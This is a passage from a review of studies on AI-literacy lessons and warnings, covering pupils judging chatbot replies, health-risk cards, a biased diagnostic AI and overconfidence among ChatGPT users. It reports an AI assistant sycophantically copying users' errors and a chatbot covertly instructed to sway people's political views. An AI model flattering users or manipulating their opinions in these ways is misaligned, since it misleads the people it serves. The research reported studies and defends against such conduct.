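Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Both groups judged replies to complete prompts more accurately than replies to incomplete ones, and the workshop widened that gap (p = .012). This is indirect evidence that the workshop helped pupils tell good replies from poor ones, because Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy. They used the type of prompt as a guide to the quality of the reply, after confirming that the incomplete prompts usually produced poor replies.

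The workshop group had a d' of 0.53 for the prompts and the other pupils 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it. Rewriting a prompt takes some skill. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they kept it, but workshop pupils did not score lower.

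The school timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would inflate the workshop group's results. The other group had no alternative lesson, so the benefit could come partly from two hours of extra attention to the subject.

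The workshop had no significant effect on any of six reported attitudes to AI, including trust, after correction for multiple tests. Pupils' attitude scores were also unrelated to their final marks (r = .01). A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have missed most of what the workshop seems to have done.

Lessons on prompting can also improve a chatbot's advice, leaving users fewer errors to catch even if they get no better at catching them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Poor first rankings led to poor advice because the assistant tended to go along with users' mistakes, which is known as sycophancy. Training people to prompt against sycophancy made the assistant copy their errors less often, but didn't stop it altogether.

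### A warning about persuasion

A much shorter intervention had one of the clearest effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. If a participant had a clear view, the chatbot argued the opposite side.

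Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. People who saw no warning moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The warning cut such shifts by 48% on average (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

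General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 more with the warning than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand infer that the warning protected people against persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. The confidence interval partly supports this, since it excludes an extra fall of more than about 2.4 points.

As with LLMimic, the experiments can't show whether people became better judges of arguments or just harder to persuade, because they didn't compare good persuasion with bad. In the housing experiment, the chatbot used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others, but the warning's effect didn't differ significantly between these groups or in the other comparisons. The researchers call for tests of persuasion that benefits people, such as correcting a false belief.

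The warning contains no explicit metaphor, but it describes LLMs in human terms. Participants read that LLMs sometimes make "honest mistakes" and can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information". Bender and Inie would object to such wording, but it may have been useful here because people know how to deal with someone who has a motive. The warning resembles Gulati and Oliver's comparison of a chatbot to a skilled salesperson, but doesn't mention a salesperson. Showing that the salesperson comparison adds anything would require an experiment in which it protects people better than this short warning does.

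In the second experiment, some participants got the general warning and were also told which side the chatbot would take, but the added detail made little difference. Their opinions moved about 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning.

### Health advice: lower trust and more selective use

Warnings about health advice have had a larger effect on trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 Americans either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of LLMs. Each card named a risk, either general or specific to health, and gave an example of a bad reply to a health question. Half of the card designs also explained why the risks arise, for example by describing the role of probability in generating text.

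Average trust in LLMs for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45). Health-specific risks reduced trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining how the risks arise made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that a better account of next-word prediction may not change behaviour by itself.

The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer group. Zhou and colleagues had hoped for an increase, but more confidence wouldn't necessarily have been better. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew less about LLMs were more confident, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced. With the cards, people who did well on a two-question quiz about AI became more confident, while those who did badly lost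 more trust without gaining confidence.

People who saw the cards showed some signs of selectivity. Compared with the disclaimer group, they leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment, but their preferences for lifestyle advice and emotional companionship hardly changed. These tests were exploratory. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so d' can't be calculated from it.

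In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) found a sharper distinction between types of question. They studied 592 Australian ChatGPT users without a university education. Participants watched a 3-minute 40-second animation, looked at seven images with the same content, or saw an unrelated poster about healthy eating. The images included examples of questions to ask ChatGPT and questions to avoid. The lesson relied more on these examples and basic facts about ChatGPT than on comparing it to something else.

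| Measure (1–5) | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask higher-risk questions, such as whether a particular relative should take corticosteroids for gout. They did not reduce willingness to ask lower-risk questions, such as what gout is, even though trust fell overall.

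People who had seen the lessons therefore distinguished more sharply between kinds of question, which is a coarse form of calibration, but they might be no better at spotting a wrong answer about gout. Ayre and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do when worried about a symptom. The value of avoiding a question depends on what the person does instead. Someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT whether to see a doctor might see one, or might do nothing.

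The lessons reflect what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, when the researchers developed the main messages. The researchers note that a search feature OpenAI introduced later overcomes some of ChatGPT's key limitations. As chatbots improve, a list of questions to avoid can go out of date, just as a metaphor can. The animation's advantage over the images might be due as much to viewing time as to format, since viewers had to stay for the whole film but could leave the images after a minute.

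### Warnings about a biased medical AI

Some error warnings have been tested with both right and wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples positive or negative. It was wrong about all 10 samples of one type and right about the other 50. It wasn't a chatbot and gave no explanations.

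In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some received no figure. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares the samples the AI got wrong with samples it got right that had a similar difference in number between the two colours.

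| Experiment and message | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First, no figure | 29% | 5% |
| First, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second, no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Second, general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Third, general warning | 32% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, the messages reduced over-reliance with little or no increase in under-reliance. On these averages, discrimination (d') rose from about 2.2 to 2.6 with the "20% wrong" message and from 2.1 to 2.5 with the general warning. Participants could improve because they could see the cells for themselves and didn't have to guess from the AI's manner whether it was right. The warning probably prompted them to look more carefully.

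The third experiment, with 243 people, weakens this conclusion. It repeated the second with the same warning, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was switched on. A new comparison group that worked without the AI made the relevant mistake only 4% of the time. Over all 60 samples, this group made about half as many mistakes as the people who had the AI's help, with or without the warning.

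Vicente and Matute see a benefit from the warning even after the AI was switched off, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly in the direct test of that benefit. People who had worked with the AI went on to make its mistakes at a rate of 24% without the warning and 15% with it, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had worked alone.

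The researchers also recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy. The results favoured this, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was far from statistically significant. Giving people either figure may matter more than which one they get.

### Length, timing, cues and the chance to check

The length of a lesson doesn't explain these results. A few sentences roughly halved political persuasion, while a four-minute text left pupils accepting about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Even people with long training can be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions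 with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. Because all the doctors had taken the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

Timing doesn't explain the results either. The persuasion warning came just before the conversation, but the Estonian pupils also read their lesson just before the puzzles, and the French workshop seems to have helped two days later. A reminder may still be useful during a long task. In the first tissue experiment, people who weren't given an error rate followed more of the wrong advice as the task went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed cautious.

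The kind of cue probably matters more. A cue helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it applies more often to the wrong ones. "ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths" doesn't help anyone tell four right maths solutions from four wrong ones, though it might help someone choosing between asking about maths and asking about history. The Australian lessons gave people a cue for distinguishing between questions, and the French pupils learned to look for information missing from a prompt. Puppart and Aru describe an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which another cue, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, reduced over-reliance.

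People also need some way to act on their doubts. Participants could count the cells in a tissue sample, and the French pupils could rewrite a prompt or ask again. The Estonian pupils could only solve a puzzle themselves, and they usually failed. This is the most plausible reason the two school studies differed, but none of these experiments varied people's ability to check while keeping the lesson the same. Practice may also explain the difference, but the workshop combined it with more time, group discussion and live use of a chatbot, so its separate effect is unknown.

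Some of the apparent successes also faced an easier test than the Estonian lesson, because suspicion alone is enough to reduce trust or make people resist a chatbot that always argues against them.

### When people who know more about AI overrate themselves

Even a lesson that teaches people a lot about AI may leave them overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group from an earlier study that worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by four points on average.

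People with higher AI literacy scores were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern even though participants could earn extra money by estimating their scores accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also reports that most people prompted ChatGPT only once per question, often by pasting the question in and accepting the reply.

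This doesn't show that lessons about AI cause overconfidence, because Fernandes and colleagues compared people who already differed in literacy. They measured literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own knowledge and skills, so anyone inclined to overrate themselves could score high on it and also overestimate their test result. The two-question quiz in the health experiment measured knowledge more directly, and people who scored lower on it were more confident before they had seen any risk cards.

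The difference between feeling informed and making good decisions matters when judging lessons. LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they made slightly fewer appropriate decisions than those who read only the introduction.
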